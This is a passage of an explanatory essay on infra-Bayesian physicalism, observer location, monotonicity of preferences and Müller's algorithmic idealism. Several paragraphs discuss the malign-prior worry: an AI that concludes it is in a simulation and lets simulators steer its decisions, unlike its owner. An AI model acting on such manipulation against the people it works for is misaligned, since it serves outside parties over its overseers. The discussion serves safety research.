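The size of the saving depends on a prior that nobody has fully specified. Filan asked whether somebody has to state which physical situations count as which programs. Kosoy answered that the prior allows every possible link between physics and computation, and that evidence then narrows them down. She and Appel didn't define a simplicity prior over these hypotheses, although she thought a variant of Solomonoff's construction would work. Until somebody writes it out, we can't count the bits in the link between quantum fields and the steps of a program. Kosoy and Appel expect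 no penalty, since the physics can be written in whatever terms suit it best. If the link turned out to need thousands of bits, it would in effect contain part of the read-out rule, and the saving would be smaller.

They proved that the formalism agrees with the older one where it should. When they translated an ordinary Cartesian environment into a physicalist hypothesis and applied the bridge transform, the universe ran the agent's program on exactly the histories that occur, and the agent's expected loss was unchanged. They did not prove that a physicalist agent learns faster. Kosoy told Filan that their ideas should support at least some simple guarantees. For example, if a harmless experiment reveals which universe the agent is in, the agent should do as well as if it had known from the start.

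### Copies, false memories and branches

A physicalist agent doesn't count its copies. In Kosoy's view, the universe either runs the program on a given input or it doesn't, and how many times it does so is not well defined. She asks whether two servers in separate rooms are two copies, whether they still are when they stand side by side, and whether one computer that calculates every byte twice to guard against cosmic rays is two copies. Finney used computers joined by adjustable wires to argue that a larger computer should have more weight. Similar cases lead Kosoy to give up the idea of a number of copies, so large and slow observers lose the advantage they have under the universal prior.

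A hypothesis can still imply that the universe runs the agent's program on several different inputs. If the program runs on both "red room" and "green room", both experiences occur. If it runs on every possible input, the hypothesis predicts no particular experience. Kosoy and Appel point out that such a hypothesis usually has little influence on the agent's decisions, because everything happens in it whatever the agent decides. The giant universe that runs all computations, which Christiano raised as an objection to the two-part prior, should therefore do little harm here.

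False memories need a separate rule, because somebody could run the agent's program on an invented past. An agent that took this possibility fully into account could never trust its memory enough to learn. Kosoy and Appel's agent takes responsibility for its action after a given history only if the universe also ran its program on every earlier stage of that history and the remembered actions are the ones the program would have taken. Sleep doesn't violate this condition, because the sequence of observations resumes where it stopped.

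Kosoy also described to Filan a way to treat quantum mechanics that would remove the branch from the address. In it, every measurable quantity has one actual value. The Born rule gives the probabilities for each quantity separately, but the hypothesis doesn't specify the correlations between them. Because the agent plans for the worst case, the correlations that matter to its decisions are the ones that require the fewest computations. The result is a single world with ordinary randomness, except in experiments that put the agent into a superposition. She said in 2022 that she had only sketched the proof. The account violates locality, the principle that distant events can't influence one another instantly, but as far as she could tell it is consistent with special relativity.

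### Agreement between agents in one universe

The economist Robert Aumann proved that two people with the same prior must assign a claim the same probability if their probabilities for it are common knowledge. Cartesian agents don't share a prior, even if they are in the same room and use the same formula, because each one's prior concerns its own inputs. Kosoy sees the malign prior as a case of this. An AI and its owner have the same evidence about the world, but the AI concludes that it is in a simulation and the owner has no reason to.

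She conjectures that physicalist agents in the same universe would satisfy a theorem like Aumann's agreement theorem, because none of them privileges its own point of view. The AI could then become confident that simulators were feeding it data only if its owner should be confident of it too. The conjecture is unproven, and even if true it wouldn't make manipulation impossible. Kosoy and Appel say that simulators can still attack a physicalist agent, but that without the bridge-rule penalty on the true hypothesis, the malign ones should no longer be overwhelmingly more likely than it. The agent could then wait until its plausible hypotheses agree, which is feasible when the gap in probability is small.

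The simulators could still have an advantage, unrelated to location, if their laws were simpler than ours and they could build our universe into theirs with few extra bits. But the physicalist agent would no longer face the difference of thousands of bits that a read-out rule might create.

### Preferences that always favour more computation

Kosoy and Appel's main objection to their own formalism is the monotonicity principle, which requires that an agent never regard running more programs as worse. The requirement arises because the bridge transform can establish that a program is running but never that it isn't. In the last row of the lamp table, for example, the program might be running in some finer structure of the universe that the description leaves out. An agent that plans for the worst case therefore gains nothing by preventing a program from running, because in the worst case it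 runs anyway.

Kosoy illustrates the consequence with an agent that can have only two experiences, a red room and a green room. Having neither must be the worst outcome or tied for worst, and having both must be the best or tied for best. The agent could not prefer nonexistence to the red room, even if it found the room agonizing. Death is therefore the worst thing that can happen to a selfish agent. For an unselfish agent, the worst outcome is the destruction of everything it cares about, and no possible world is worse than nothing at all.

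Most people think some lives and some worlds are worse than nothing. Kosoy and Appel favoured the response that humans are not perfect physicalists, since evolution had no reason to make us so. They also considered that the formalism might be wrong, that apparent preferences for death might reflect a belief in some kind of afterlife, and that we should perhaps accept the principle. A year later, Kosoy still considered this the strongest objection, and every solution she knew required accepting something philosophically strange.

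*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* removes the restriction by replacing the bridge transform. It calls the original version liberal because the agent must always allow for the possibility that every computation is running. The new, conservative version starts from the same set of possibilities but keeps only those in which physics settles as little about computation as the evidence allows, then adds back what it needs for consistency. When the lamp ignores the program, a conservative agent can conclude that the program isn't running, and can prefer that it not run. As in the original, a hypothesis can't be certain that 7 × 9 is 63 unless something computes the product.

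Kosoy and Appel had considered keeping only these extreme possibilities in 2021 and decided against it. They wanted a more detailed description of the same world always to narrow the agent's uncertainty. Keeping only the extreme possibilities breaks that property, and they expected its loss to interfere with learning. Escaping monotonicity this way may therefore make learning harder. The cost of location doesn't change, since the agent finds itself by its source code in both versions.

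### Whether a Cartesian agent would become a physicalist

The universal prior includes every computable hypothesis, but an ideal inductor has no finite program for physicalism. Such a program would compute the physics, search it for the inductor's own source code, and print the inputs it finds there. It would need no address, but it would have to contain the source code. AIXI and Solomonoff induction are uncomputable, so they have no finite source code, and the program would be infinitely long.

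Computable agents do better, but the improvement is limited. Kosoy and Appel point out that an agent's intelligence, as measured by the universal prior, can't exceed the length of its shortest description. A highly intelligent Cartesian agent must therefore have long code, and a hypothesis that contains this code starts with very little weight. If the code takes a million bits, the physicalist program is longer than every estimate of the bridge rule it would replace, except Steiner's guess for a human being. Translating a Cartesian hypothesis into physicalist terms also requires the agent's source code, so an intelligent physicalist starts out almost certain that it isn't separate from its environment.

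Kosoy later became less sure that a Cartesian agent is stuck, and told Filan that the answer may differ for an agent that can run experiments on a computer. Her toy example is an AIXI whose computer can solve the halting problem, which no ordinary computer can. AIXI is then a short program on that computer, and a hypothesis can refer to it in a few bits. Perhaps some realistic agents could also find short versions of themselves to run. Physicalism would then emerge from a Cartesian prior and reduce some of the problems, although Kosoy still saw advantages in building it in from the start. A short physicalist program would be one of the truthful shortcuts that could reduce the simulators' lead.

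### Starting from the observer

*Algorithmic idealism* (Müller 2024) begins with a terminally ill patient in 2048. A company will scan the patient's body after death and simulate the person a few days later. The patient asks the doctor, "Will I really wake up in the computer simulation?" The doctor, a former physicist, laughs and says that this isn't a question, since the patient already knows that there is a human being now and that a computer will be running a simulation later.

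Müller thinks that the question is real and that its answer can only be verified privately. Interviewing the simulated person doesn't help, because the person would report having just woken from the deathbed even if the original patient had died and been replaced by a duplicate with false memories. Complete knowledge of the universe doesn't answer the patient's question, and Srednicki and Hartle fill this gap with a xerographic distribution.

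Müller notes that "Where am I?" often has an ordinary answer, because one can replace "I" with a name and an identification number and then look up the facts. A unique feed identifies a camera in the same way. The question is harder when several cameras have sent identical feeds so far.

He adds an argument from quantum theory. In a thought experiment by Bong and colleagues, Charlie and Debbie each measure one of two entangled particles, each in a sealed laboratory. Outside, Alice and Bob each either ask the person inside for the result or perform a quantum measurement on the whole laboratory. If the outside results violate a certain inequality, no single probability distribution can cover what all four people observe, provided that influences are local and the experimenters' choices are free of hidden coordination. It would then be impossible to work out everyone's expectations by first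 listing the facts of the world and then locating each person among them. The theorem doesn't rule out physics plus a pointer, which works this way, because a program that computes a universe can violate locality, since its instructions can refer to any part of the record.

Müller instead treats the chances of what an observer will experience next as fundamental. The 2020 version of his theory has a single postulate, that universal induction determines these chances. The 2024 version has two postulates, which can be formalized in several ways, all using algorithmic information theory. In the simplest picture, an observer whose state so far is the string x will see a 1 next with a probability of about M(x1)/M(x). An inductor would use that ratio to predict the world, but Müller takes it to be the actual chance, which depends only on the observer's state. The theory doesn't start from a universe,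 so it has no step at which somebody must specify a place, time or branch.

Under a uniform xerographic distribution, we should expect chaos in a universe where Boltzmann brains outnumber ordinary observers. Under Müller's theory, we should never bet on being a Boltzmann brain, however many there are, because the number of brains in a universe doesn't appear in the calculation. If an observer's experience has been lawful for n steps, the shortest programs for it continue the laws. A program that switches to chaos at step n needs extra bits to encode n, so chaos gets only a small share of the weight. The universal prior with addresses also makes the brains negligible, but it does so because almost every address in the late universe points to empty space.

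The theory also implies that shutting down a computer simulation doesn't generally end the experiences of its inhabitants, since their next states don't depend on any particular machine. It predicts that observers will seem to live in an objective external world, which is an approximate description of how their experiences unfold. Müller doesn't start by assuming that this world exists. Many physicists will think this gives up too much, since a shared world explains very simply why different people's measurements agree.

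The bridge rule's bits still count in Müller's theory. The sum M(x) runs over programs, and a program that computes a universe still has to find x in it. If simulators can produce x with a shorter program, they have more weight in the sum than the honest program, just as they do for an inductor. But the weight has a different meaning. Suppose that simulators' programs dominate the sum for some observer and are about to print a 1 where our physics would give a 0. An inductor in our universe would be wrong to predict a 1, but in Müller's theory the observer will probably see it.

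The choice of universal computer also matters more if the universal prior determines real chances. For an inductor, two computers that assign different program lengths only give different starting points, and the difference shrinks as data arrives. But if the prior determines real chances, the choice of computer changes the chances of what happens next, and an observer's state alone does not determine which computer is right.
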